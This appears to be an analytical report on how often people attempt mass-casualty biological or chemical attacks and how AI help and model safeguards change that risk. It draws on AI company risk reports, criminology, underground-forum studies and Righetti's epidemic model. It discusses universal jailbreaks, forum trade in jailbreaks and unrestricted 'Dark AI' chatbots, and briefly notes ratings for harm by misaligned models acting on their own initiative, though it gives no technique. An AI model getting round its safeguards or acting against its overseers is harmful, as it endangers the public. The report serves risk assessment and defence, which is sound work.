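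Most of what Anthropic writes about likelihood concerns the narrower question of how an attacker who had decided to try would get help from the model. In a May 2025 safeguards report, it undertook to find and obstruct the "most salient and high-likelihood paths" to a weapon. In February it listed eight routes, one of them redacted, and thought the most likely was a publicly known universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any question in a given field.

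Anthropic had expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. As of February, it knew of none in at least the previous six months. It rated the overall risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". That rating depends heavily on how hard it would be for an attacker to get past the safeguards, and much less on any finding about how many attackers there are.

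### Novel weapons and the first published probabilities

Anthropic's argument about novel weapons is different because the company concedes that the disaster is improbable. A well-resourced group would have to try to design an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon, succeed, and then release it, deliberately or by accident. In February Anthropic called each of these steps plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely".

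The company gave the threat priority anyway, because the damage could exceed that of any threat outside the report. It rated the current risk "low", a step above its rating for known weapons, but with substantial uncertainty. It did not think its models could yet help much with such a project, but it had not worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most.

Splitting the sequence into steps separates the decision to acquire a weapon from the decision to release it, which a single attempt rate would combine. These decisions could have very different probabilities, since a government might build a weapon to deter its enemies and never intend to use it. An accidental release wouldn't require any wish to kill.

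There is better evidence of willing actors among states than among lone amateurs. Anthropic cites a US State Department report on arms control as credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company also cites the US Intelligence Community's judgement, in its 2026 threat assessment, that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes. But an ordinary weapons programme isn't necessarily trying to make something worse than COVID-19, which is what Anthropic fears, so this evidence doesn't show how often anyone attempts it.

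Anthropic gave numerical estimates for the three steps in its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026. The first three rows below are those estimates as Zvi Mowshowitz gives them in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and the last two are calculated by multiplication.

| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| A given actor makes the attempt | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt produces a weapon much worse than COVID-19 | 1% | 10% |
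| Someone releases the weapon, per decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three, for one actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All three, for ten actors | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

Mowshowitz reports overall estimates of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. The three steps give this range if there are about ten actors. The number ten is inferred from the arithmetic, and Mowshowitz asks how many threat actors Anthropic has in mind.

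The top of the range is 400 times the bottom. At $16 trillion per event, the figure for COVID-19, the expected harm is between $80 million and $32 billion a year. If the damage were ten times that of COVID-19, which is roughly the minimum Anthropic anticipates, the expected harm would be between $800 million and $320 billion a year. Even a range this wide is far more informative than "highly unlikely", because a critic can point to the step that looks wrong.

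Mowshowitz disputes several of the estimates. A 1 to 10 percent chance of an attempt seems low to him if the actors include large nations that believe they could succeed, especially since Anthropic says that secret programmes are probably operating. He argues that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps. He also considers the estimate for release "crazy low", particularly for accidents. He agrees that very few people want to carry out such attacks, and expects that nobody will do so until well after AI has made it possible for some of those people.

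His objection about success matters whenever these numbers are used, because a fixed estimate of 1 to 10 percent describes the risk at only one level of AI ability. It doesn't show how much a particular model adds to that risk.

### Why the ratings changed in August

Anthropic also corrected its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low" in the August report. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article by The Next Web, connects the report's weapons section to a gap in the company's safeguards. Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover some contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026.

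Anthropic therefore made the correction because it had learned that its model was easier to misuse than it had thought, not because it had new evidence about attackers. In the expected-harm formula, this affects the chance of success but not the share of people who try. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic worried mainly that the gap might be a sign of other similar mistakes. That reaction is sensible if hardly any of the contractors wanted a weapon, but it relies on a judgement about their motives.

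The other rating Anthropic raised was for misaligned AI, or harm that models might do on their own initiative. It moved from "very low" to "low", and Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The rating for novel weapons stayed at "low". Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves cyberattacks by people off its list of core threats, although he understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough by themselves. He also points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the corrected rating means the risk is twice as high or a hundred times as high.

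### What the other companies publish about likelihood

OpenAI estimates both the probability and the severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and is still developing a method for assessing harmful manipulation. It lists the kinds of evidence it may use, including outside research, literature reviews, market analyses, expert advice, monitoring after release and incident investigations. But it doesn't publish the resulting probabilities, so readers can't tell whether it expects an attempted pathogen attack every year or every century.

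A footnote in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework about harms that have never happened gives a good reason not to rely on the historical record alone, but it gives no method for estimating how often attacks will be attempted when there is no record. A company that accepted the footnote would still have to decide whether to expect one attempt every ten years or one every thousand years.

Google's cyber threshold more obviously depends on an assumption about how many people will attack, because nobody can calculate expected harm without one. Google doesn't publish that assumption. Past attempts may count only when Google judges residual risk, so a record of few attempts could help justify a release but has no stated role in setting the threshold.

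The Frontier Model Forum's requirement of a credible path to harm, like OpenAI's "plausible" criterion, is easier to satisfy than Anthropic's comparison with history.

### Where motive does enter

Companies have to make assumptions about motive when they decide whom to trust with a model. Anthropic usually can't infer a person's purpose from their questions. It says sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. When the company released its Fable 5 model, it blocked almost all biology queries, regardless of who was asking.

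Anthropic exempts users from its filters if their work requires unfiltered answers. According to the February Risk Report, staff vet these users by hand. One large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. A separate government product was available without the filters to users with US security clearances, which millions of people hold. In November 2025 Anthropic began granting exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who need them, and considering whether an organisation's activities could substantially increase the risk of harm.

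Many of the people with exemptions are presumably trained biologists, who would be among Anthropic's most dangerous users if judged by skill alone. The company gives them fuller access because their employer, job or clearance is evidence that they don't want to hurt anyone. In effect, Anthropic is judging that so few vetted specialists would attempt an attack that thousands of exemptions add little risk. It calls it unlikely, "though not implausible", that an attacker would gain this access by passing the vetting or by stealing it from a trusted customer.

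Anthropic also assumes that the attacker is patient. Making a biological weapon takes months, so the company expects an amateur to need dozens of answers over weeks or longer. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks that work on nearly every question and leave the model's answers accurate, because one that works only once or makes the answers worse would help this attacker much less.

This assumption affects the estimated size of the threat as well as the design of the safeguards. Many people may have a violent impulse, but far fewer would work on a weapon for months despite repeated failures and a growing risk of arrest. If Anthropic is right about how long the work takes, the relevant attempt rate is the one among these unusually persistent people. Anthropic admits it could be wrong, because someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. Mowshowitz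 thinks a single conversation could matter a lot if the attacker was stuck on only one step.

Anthropic also appears to assume that attackers are cautious. It thinks someone is unlikely to buy a secret jailbreak on the black market, partly because the purchase would add to the buyer's risk of detection. It assumes that money can motivate people who find jailbreaks, and pays up to $45,000 for each new universal one. It also looks for signs that jailbreaks are worth more elsewhere, because a higher price could tempt finders to sell to someone else. Anthropic says much less about why anyone would want the weapon than about what motivates jailbreak sellers and might deter buyers.

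## What does criminology say about who commits such crimes and what stops them?

Criminologists have long studied why some people who could commit a crime go ahead and others don't. Most of their research concerns burglary, theft and fraud, so it is a better guide to crime for profit than to mass killing. Still, their main theories lead to fairly definite predictions about how the attempt rate changes when a tool such as AI makes an offence easier.

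### Weighing gains against costs

The simplest theory comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), he assumed that people commit an offence if its expected utility is greater than what they could get by using their time and other resources in another way. He wrote the expected utility as:

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms, p is the chance of conviction, and U is how much the person values a given income. For someone indifferent to risk, the offence is worth committing if Y − pf, the gain minus the expected punishment, exceeds the value of the best alternative.

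Suppose a fraud takes a month and brings in $6,000. The chance of conviction is 2 percent and the punishment is as bad as losing $100,000, so the expected punishment is $2,000 and the fraud is worth $4,000. Someone who can earn $4,500 a month in a legal job will choose the job. If an AI model cuts the work to half a month, the fraudster gives up only $2,250 in wages, and the fraud becomes the better choice. Doubling the chance of conviction would then reduce the fraud's value to $2,000, making the job the better choice again.

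Becker argued that criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motivation. This describes fraud reasonably well, because almost everyone has a use for money and many people may be close to the point where they would gain from committing a crime. It fits mass murder less well. The income term in Becker's formula, Y, includes "psychic" income, so the formula can accommodate someone who wants to kill. But for nearly everyone that income would be hugely negative, and it would stay negative even if AI reduced the effort to zero.

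Legal wages matter in this model too, since better-paid legal work makes crime less attractive. AI could therefore increase crime by reducing what people can earn legally, even if it gave criminals no help, and filtering an AI model's answers would not prevent this. There are signs of this effect in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of underground forums by Hughes, Collier and Thomas of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. During the first half of 2026, many forum members reported that prices for software work were falling and freelance jobs were becoming scarce. In one typical thread, people were supplementing their income from fraud with low-paid manual work.

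Becker also tried to explain why judges commonly believe that the chance of conviction deters people more than the severity of the sentence. In his model, it does if offenders like taking risks. Two early studies he cites, both of seven serious crimes in the United States, usually found that the chance of conviction had the larger effect. AI companies can't lengthen sentences, but they can make detection more likely by monitoring accounts and reporting serious cases to the police. The threat of punishment does little to deter an attacker who expects to die, although the prospect of failing might still deter them.

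The criminologists Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke developed a less abstract version, the rational choice perspective. In *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (2003), they separate the decision to become involved in a type of crime from the decisions an offender makes while committing it. First, someone who wants something ordinary, such as money or excitement, comes to see a crime as the best way to get it. The person weighs any moral scruples at this stage. After that, the offender thinks mainly about effort, risk and reward.

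Easier tools mostly affect the later decisions. They might also affect the first one by making a crime look like a practical solution, which is easy to imagine for fraud. Almost everybody rejects mass killing at the first decision, so making it easier affects few people.

Cornish and Clarke also distinguish "predatory" offenders, who have few scruples, from "mundane" ones, who pad their expenses or drive too fast but prefer to think of themselves as honest. A chatbot's reminder that faking a receipt is fraud might stop an employee from padding a claim, but it would not stop a ransomware gang.

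### Opportunities and the steps of a crime

Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979, puts less weight on the offender's reasoning. According to the theory, a crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target without a capable guardian present, such as a neighbour who would notice a break-in. Cohen and Felson used it to explain why American burglary rose in the prosperous 1960s. More homes stood empty during the day, and homes held more goods light enough to carry away. Crime could therefore rise even if the number of people inclined to steal stayed the same.

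AI can change all three elements of an online fraud. Translation lets swindlers reach victims whose language they don't speak. Spam filters and other automated guardians look for repeated patterns, and Hughes and colleagues expect them to work less well against text that varies like human writing. Targets for a pathogen attack were never scarce, and guardians such as suppliers who check their customers would remain in place. AI would mainly affect how many people have the skill to be offenders.

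Situational crime prevention means trying to reduce crime by changing these circumstances rather than the people. A steering lock makes a car harder to steal, whoever the thief is, and a model that refuses to write ransomware works in much the same way. Cornish points out in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* that such measures can work before anyone has identified an offender.

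This partly justifies the safety frameworks' practice of describing attackers by their skill and mostly leaving out their motives. But Cornish adds that the people designing preventive measures still need to know what an offender wants. Joyriders and gangs that export stolen cars both start by taking a car, but they do it differently, and stopping them may require different obstacles. He therefore thinks that prevention specific to a crime is also specific to a motive.

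To find the right obstacles, Cornish proposed writing a "crime script", which lists every step of an offence in order. He borrowed the idea from cognitive science, where a restaurant script runs from entering and ordering to paying and leaving. In a mugging, the offender prepares, enters the setting, waits for the right conditions, commits the act, deals with the aftermath and gets away. The offender can fail at any step, so each one is an opportunity for prevention. In *Rewriting the Script*, Ekblom and Gill (2015) criticised the concept's theoretical basis as unclear and too narrow, but they wanted to strengthen the method and noted that more and more researchers were using it.

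The table gives a simplified script for romance fraud, in which a swindler poses as a lover. Its second and third columns draw on forum discussions that Hughes and colleagues found.

| Step | Use of AI | What still gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Open convincing accounts | Faked images and video to pass identity checks | Device checks, which offenders evade with banks of mobile phones |
| Reach victims | Bots that post at irregular, human-like intervals | Platforms that detect and ban bots |
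| Keep up conversations | Chatbots that write to many victims at once | Suspicious victims, and replies that a person must review |
| Prove the lover is real | Cloned voices, doctored photos and occasionally live faked video | The cost of equipment, and doubts about how well it works |
| Collect the money | Almost no discussion of AI | Work that offenders still do by hand |

AI helps with most of these steps, but a fraudster who can talk to ten times as many victims still has to collect ten times as many payments. A pathogen attack takes more steps, many of them physical. Help with planning wouldn't remove a bottleneck in the physical steps, and each extra step gives suppliers, colleagues or the police another chance to notice.

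### What members of underground forums do with AI

If a lack of technical skill were the main thing keeping people out of cybercrime, AI should have brought in a wave of beginners. Hughes and colleagues looked for one in a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They selected 97,895 threads about AI from November 2022 to December 2025 and analysed about 3,200 closely. They later added data up to July 2026.

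They found little sign that AI had helped beginners, probably because beginners didn't need it. Most modern cybercrime relies on tools that someone else made, and offenders can download a ready-made script or rent a whole service with customer support. When the skill needed is already low, Becker's model predicts that lowering it further will attract few new offenders. Beginners who did try to write their own tools with AI often couldn't tell what was wrong when the code failed. Skilled members benefited more from AI, mainly by saving time on ordinary programming.

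Sellers advertised "Dark AI" services as chatbots without safeguards. These attracted much interest, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone used them successfully. People claiming to have built one admitted that it was just an "unrestricted ChatGPT" and that a well-known jailbreak would work as well or better. Newcomers also wanted company and a reputation among other hackers, which a chatbot can't easily provide.

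AI made more difference to schemes that earn very little per attempt, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. These were already highly automated, and their operators had a strong reason to cut the work per attempt further. One method for mass-producing e-books was typical of schemes that might bring in a few hundred dollars a week. So the prediction seems to hold in a narrower form. Where effort per attempt was the limit, AI let existing offenders make more attempts, which Murray and colleagues call volume uplift, but it is much less clear that AI created new offenders.

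By early 2026, forum members routinely used Claude for coding, much as legitimate programmers did. As coding became easier, a new complaint became common. People announced that they had finished a project with AI, then found they couldn't make any money from it.

The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it misses invitation-only gangs and people who keep their methods to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had produced real breakthroughs, someone would be selling tools or guides based on them. That is plausible for tools, but less so for a method that stops working once too many people know it. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts covered a different group of offenders and had more worrying results, finding that people used AI in the later stages of attacks. The forum data also predate Astra, the OpenAI model that reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Beginners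 who can't correct a model's mistakes may do much better with a model that makes fewer.

### Why so few people attempt mass murder by disease

People's reasons for wanting mass death vary widely, whereas a fraudster's motive is easy to understand. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, wrote in 1975 that terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. He was describing groups with political demands and supporters they could lose. He later accepted that many newer terrorists wanted both.

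Even a group that wants many deaths may not want an epidemic. A contagious disease would also kill the people the group claims to fight for, and the group couldn't stop the spread once its demands were met. These concerns would do little to deter an apocalyptic sect or a person who hates humanity. The people willing to start an epidemic are therefore likely to be a small and unusual subset even of violent extremists.

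Terrorists tend to use weapons they know. Bruce Hoffman observed in *Inside Terrorism* (1998) that groups with radical politics are often conservative in their methods and rely mostly on guns and bombs. The rational choice perspective offers an explanation, since a gun is quick, fairly reliable and needs little training. Anthropic assumes that some attackers use guns only because pathogens are too difficult, and AI could change their choice. It would matter much less to attackers whose aims a gun suits better.

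An attack also requires one person or group to have both the wish and the skill to carry it out. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million wants to cause mass death by disease and one in 10,000 has the skill. In a world of 8 billion people, 8,000 have the wish, but if the two traits are unrelated, we would expect fewer than one of them to have the skill. If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, about 80 would have both. The attempt rate among capable people would still be one in a million, but there would be a hundred times as many capable people.

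A rare motive therefore doesn't make uplift harmless. The result also depends on whether technical skill and extremist motive are unrelated. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineers were heavily overrepresented among violent Islamists, so technical training and extremism can go together in some movements.

### Can easy means create the wish?

So far, this report has treated the wish to cause harm as fixed, with AI changing only people's ability to act on it. Some criminologists doubt that wish and ability are so separate. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke (1998) argued that opportunity is itself a cause of crime. The psychologist Richard Wortley went further, arguing that situations can motivate people who had no intention of offending, by prompting, pressuring or provoking them or by weakening their moral inhibitions.

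Cornish and Clarke accept that this can happen, for instance when someone suddenly gets hold of a gun during a fight, but they think it happens only in limited circumstances. In their view, what looks like a sudden temptation is often a chance the offender had already decided to take if it came up. If they are right, a chatbot's help would matter most to people who were already looking for a way to kill.

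Some of the best evidence that the available means affect intent comes from suicide. British household gas once contained enough carbon monoxide to kill, but became much less toxic during the 1960s and 1970s. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that suicides by gas fell markedly in every age and sex group as carbon monoxide content fell. The total suicide rate in England and Wales dropped by about 30 percent over the period. The total would have stayed roughly the same if everyone who would have used gas had been determined to die by any available method.

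However, Kreitman also reports that suicides by other methods generally rose, and the benefit seemed smaller in Scotland and the Netherlands. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, concluded that an unrelated rise in other methods had hidden the benefit in those two places. They may be right, but it is hard to distinguish an unrelated rise from one caused by people switching methods.

How much of this applies to pathogens is uncertain. Gas was available in almost every home and required no preparation, so a person could act on an impulse that might have passed by morning. Making a biological weapon takes months, so an attacker's intent has to last that long. The gas evidence is therefore a stronger reason to worry about AI that could make the whole project quick and simple than about AI that makes a long project somewhat shorter.

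### Where blocked offenders go

Critics have long objected that blocking one opportunity for crime just sends offenders elsewhere. Criminologists call this displacement, and it can mean switching to a different target, method or tool. In *Situational crime prevention*, Clarke (1980) described the conventional form of the objection, which is that the impulse to offend will come out on another occasion, perhaps in a more harmful way.

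Displacement happens, but it is usually far from complete. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures. They found displacement in 26 percent of the cases where researchers had looked for it. In 27 percent they found a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also fell beyond the places or targets that the measure protected. When displacement did occur, it tended to be smaller than the measure's reduction in crime.

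These figures are encouraging, but they come mostly from ordinary street and property crime. Displacement is also difficult to measure, especially when offenders take up a different crime instead of moving to the next street. Hamilton-Smith noted in *Anticipated Consequences* that even a large British programme against burglary lacked good ways of measuring displacement.

How much displacement occurs depends partly on whether there is a close substitute. *Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) uses the term "choice-structuring properties" for the features that make a crime attractive or possible for a particular person, such as its payoff, its risk and the expertise it requires. Offenders should switch more readily when an alternative has similar properties. The history of household gas in the United States partly fits this idea. As gas became less toxic in the 1950s,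 car ownership was rising, and exhaust fumes offered a similar method of suicide. According to *The Effects of Detoxification of Domestic Gas on Suicide* (1990), men switched to car exhaust but women did not.

For someone blocked by a commercial chatbot, the closest substitute is often an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Its developer can't monitor how people use it or close their accounts, and a jailbreak that works on a downloaded copy will keep working.

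Hughes and colleagues observed some of this displacement. After late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks for mainstream models were hard to find and usually lasted a few days to a week. Members then discussed jailbreaks for offline open models, but they rated those models as much worse and slower and found that they needed expensive hardware. Others tried to buy resold accounts, but by 2026 a growing number of the sellers were swindlers. Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards are valuable even when people can get around them, because the extra trouble and cost make crime harder to run at scale.

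That benefit depends on how many people switch and how useful they find the substitute. Suppose a company blocks 100 offenders who would each have done $10,000 of damage, or $1 million in total. If 60 of them turn to an open model and do half as much damage with it, $300,000 of damage remains and the block has prevented $700,000. If the open model is just as useful as the original, the block prevents only $400,000 when 60 switch and nothing when all 100 do.

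Fraudsters and pathogen attackers probably differ in how readily they would switch to an open model and how much they would lose by switching. Fraudsters with thin margins may give up when their costs rise a little, but those who do switch lose little, since many open models can write a convincing scam letter. Someone prepared to spend months on a pathogen would hardly be put off by a few days of installing software, so the patience that Anthropic expects of such attackers also makes them likely to switch. But their task is much harder, and the public's protection is that the open model may not be good enough for it.

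That protection weakens as open models improve, and the best of them now trail the leading commercial models by only months. One company's safeguards may therefore delay a determined attacker rather than stop them permanently. A delay can still prevent an attack if the attacker loses interest or the police find them first.

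## How often do people try to kill on a mass scale with biological or chemical weapons?

Terrorists rarely attempt mass killings with biological or chemical weapons, and most attempts fail or kill few people. Terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, according to a review that Righetti (2025) cites in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI. Five of them died in the anthrax letter attacks of 2001.

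Attempts are much more common than deaths. One database of plots by individuals and groups outside government lists 581 attempts to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, 263 of them successful. Only 20 percent of the attempts to obtain biological weapons succeeded (26 of 130), compared with 53 percent of the attempts to obtain the other types. People acting alone made 48 of the biological attempts between 1993 and 2024, but only 13 of those were for anything other than toxins, which are poisons that can't spread from person to person.

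The totals depend on what a researcher counts as an attempt. An older review of the twentieth century found only 14 cases of terrorists interested in biological weapons, eight of whom acquired them. Databases also miss plots that the police foiled quietly or that the plotter abandoned. Public records show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people there intend to use it each year.

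Chemical attacks are easier to carry out but can't spread by themselves. Righetti calculates that attacks without a contagious disease would have to happen more than ten times a year, with over 100 deaths each, to kill 1,000 people a year, which he thinks unlikely. His main exception is anthrax produced on an industrial scale, which could kill as many people as a pandemic but probably requires a well-resourced group. A lone attacker would therefore mostly have to start an epidemic to kill on a mass scale.

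### Three well-known cases

In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon with salmonella. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. The group wanted to keep other residents from voting in a county election, which only required making them sick for a few days.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic sect, wanted mass death. It spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. It turned to the nerve agent sarin, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured thousands. Rose Hadshar, a researcher who compiled past cases for Righetti, looked for groups that might have tried to cause an epidemic if the technology had been available to them. She found one strong case, Aum, and six weaker ones.

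The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher who died before any trial. His suspected motive was to win political support for his vaccine programme.

A capable AI model might have made Aum far more dangerous, because the group had the money and the desire to kill on a mass scale but lacked the skill. It would have made little difference to Ivins, who, if the FBI was right, already had the skill but apparently did not want to kill thousands. The Rajneeshees carried out their attack without AI.

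### Inference from few or no events

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. If epidemics of this kind happen independently at a constant yearly rate r, the chance of seeing none in n years is:

e^(−rn)

Statisticians set the chance of seeing no events in n years to 5 percent and solve for the yearly rate, r. The answer, about 3/n, is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a record of no events. This is called the rule of three. For 50 years without an event, the 95 percent upper bound is 3/50, or 6 percent a year, which would mean one epidemic every 17 years on average.

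This is a weak limit. It would take 3,000 years without an event to bring the upper bound down to 0.1 percent.

A Bayesian estimate, which combines the record with a starting assumption, gives a single figure instead of a limit. But with no events in the record, the starting assumption largely determines the answer. Two standard assumptions, both meant to be neutral, give averages of 1 percent and 2 percent a year after 50 years without an attack. Someone who initially thought such attacks were almost impossible would get a much lower figure from the same record.

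A few past plots give only a rough estimate of how often such plots occur. If a researcher finds two relevant plots in 30 years, the 95 percent interval for the rate runs from about one every 124 years to one every four. The uncertainty is greater still if the researcher may have misclassified either case or missed others.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, but terrorism tends to come in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 a year in the 2010s. A widely reported attack could inspire copycats, although COVID-19 doesn't seem to have made biological weapons more appealing to Islamic State or al-Qaeda.

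A bigger problem arises if lack of skill has kept the number of attacks down. Suppose that 100,000 people have been able to start an epidemic throughout the past 50 years and none has tried. That is 5 million person-years without an attempt, which puts the upper bound on the attempt rate at 3 in 5 million, or 0.6 per million people a year. For 100,000 capable people, that allows at most 0.06 attempts a year. If AI raised the number to a million and the newcomers were just as willing, the same bound would allow up to 0.6 attempts a year, or more than one every two years.

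### Righetti's model, step by step

Righetti tries to get around this problem by estimating ability and willingness separately. He considers only attacks by one to five people who aren't working for a state or terrorist organisation, and he defines an epidemic as a contagious outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His model multiplies six numbers:

people with the background and money × share who could make the virus × share who could overcome the practical obstacles × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths

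The first three give the number of people able to act. He estimates them and the attempt rate for three groups. An arrow in the table shows how an estimate changes in his main AI scenario.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the background and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
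| Could overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The first row is the best supported. Righetti starts from American graduation figures, removes people who couldn't afford the equipment, and scales the result up to the world.

There is much less evidence for the second row. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. One earlier assessment gave novices a 0 to 5 percent chance of success and skilled individuals 55 to 75 percent. Righetti also estimates that of the people willing to spend a month on such a project, about a third would continue for three months and only 8 percent for a year. In a survey he used, most of the successes among science graduates came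 from those who would keep going for at least a year. AI would therefore have to speed up the work a great deal to help the majority who give up early.

The practical obstacles include obtaining materials and avoiding the police. Righetti's summary table labels the percentages for these obstacles as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but his calculation uses them as the share who get through. He sets that second share fairly high because anyone who has already succeeded in the laboratory is probably unusually capable.

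For all three groups, he assumes a 20 percent chance that a release causes an epidemic, with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 40 percent. He bases his estimate of deaths on natural epidemics and puts it at 2.5 million, with an interval of 100,000 to 10 million.

His main scenario begins when AI crosses two thresholds. A randomised trial would have to show that AI enables an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. AI would also have to help graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges considers satisfactory.

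### Where the attempt rates come from

For Righetti, an attempt means at least a month of real effort to turn a virus into a weapon. He considers several kinds of evidence about how many people would make one:

- **Past plots.** He starts with the 13 attempts by individuals that didn't involve toxins and assumes that half were by people with degrees. Spread over 21 million graduates and 30 years, that is about one attempt per 100 million people a year, or 0.01 per million. Many of these people may not have wanted an epidemic, but he assumes that unrecorded plots roughly make up for them.
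- **Other rare violence.** Airline pilots deliberately crash passenger planes at a rate of about one per 3 million pilots a year, and mass shootings in the United States happen at about one per 12 million adults a year. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is at least ten times rarer than either. He considers plots to assassinate American presidents a closer match.
- **Extreme beliefs.** He estimates how many people hold beliefs that might justify an epidemic, such as a hatred of humanity, and how often extremists of other kinds act violently. He treats the result as a lower bound because not every attacker has an ideology.
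- **Expert opinion.** A survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave medians of about 10 attempts per million specialists a year and 0.1 per million non-specialists. Two people's answers implied one in a thousand, which Righetti finds absurd, so he treats the survey as an upper bound.

He gives biology PhDs a rate ten times that of science graduates, since they know more about the option and are more likely to succeed. Four of his reviewers thought technical training made people less likely to turn to terrorism, and two thought the opposite.

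Righetti's figures for non-specialists are also inconsistent. In his main text, he puts presidential assassination plots at about 0.1 per million people a year. In his appendix, he divides the same 32 plots by the adult population over the whole period since the Second World War and gets one in 400 million, 40 times lower. He then estimates an overall rate for epidemic terrorism of one in a billion, or 0.001 per million, with an interval of one in 5 billion to one in 50 million (0.0002 to 0.02 per million). The model's rate for science graduates, 0.03 per million, is 30 times higher than that estimate and above the interval.

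### The results and the reviewers

Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing a value for every input from its range. The table gives the medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. It also gives the median answers of eleven reviewers (six experts and five superforecasters) who studied a draft and made their own estimates.

| | Without the AI scenario | With AI past both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
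| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers: yearly chance | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Reviewers: deaths per year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

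Righetti estimates that AI past both thresholds would add 12,000 deaths a year. He follows US government practice and values each life at about $8.75 million, so the added harm comes to about $100 billion a year. He estimates 52,000 deaths a year in total if AI also helped people find more dangerous viruses.

In the AI scenario, the reviewers' medians are lower than Righetti's but of the same order of magnitude. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the reviewers had read his reasoning and seen his numbers. They also disagreed with each other, and some of their 90 percent intervals didn't overlap.

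Multiplying the rounded inputs gives somewhat different results: 0.17 percent and 4,300 deaths a year without the AI scenario, and 1.4 percent and 34,000 deaths a year with it. The death figures differ most because 2.5 million is roughly the average of a very lopsided range whose midpoint is nearer 1 million, and multiplying by an average gives a higher figure than the median of the simulations.

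Righetti calls his figures expected deaths, but they are medians, and an expected value is an average. The average is well above the median when a few very large events make up much of the total. If the simulated deaths roughly follow a lognormal curve, as many of his inputs do, his intervals imply averages of about 8,000 deaths a year without the AI scenario and nearly 60,000 with it. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, four times the headline figure.

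Different assumptions about attempt rates could easily lower the estimate. With the rounded inputs, if everyone without a biology PhD is given the appendix's attempt rate of one in a billion, still doubled in the AI scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI falls from 1.4 percent to 0.3 percent. The figure without AI falls only from 0.17 to 0.12 percent, because PhDs account for about 70 percent of the original figure. The case that AI greatly increases this risk therefore depends mainly on how willing non-specialists are to attempt an attack, and they have hardly ever had the ability to carry one out.

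The added risk also depends on whether AI makes people more willing to attempt an attack. Righetti doubles the attempt rate for non-specialists in the AI scenario because people might try more often if they thought they would succeed. With the rounded inputs, nearly half of the added risk comes from this doubling. One reviewer considered a similar increase but rejected it as "too speculative", and two others raised the same concern.

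### Does AI make novices more successful?

AI's effect on ability is easier to test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this effect in a physical laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the making of a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

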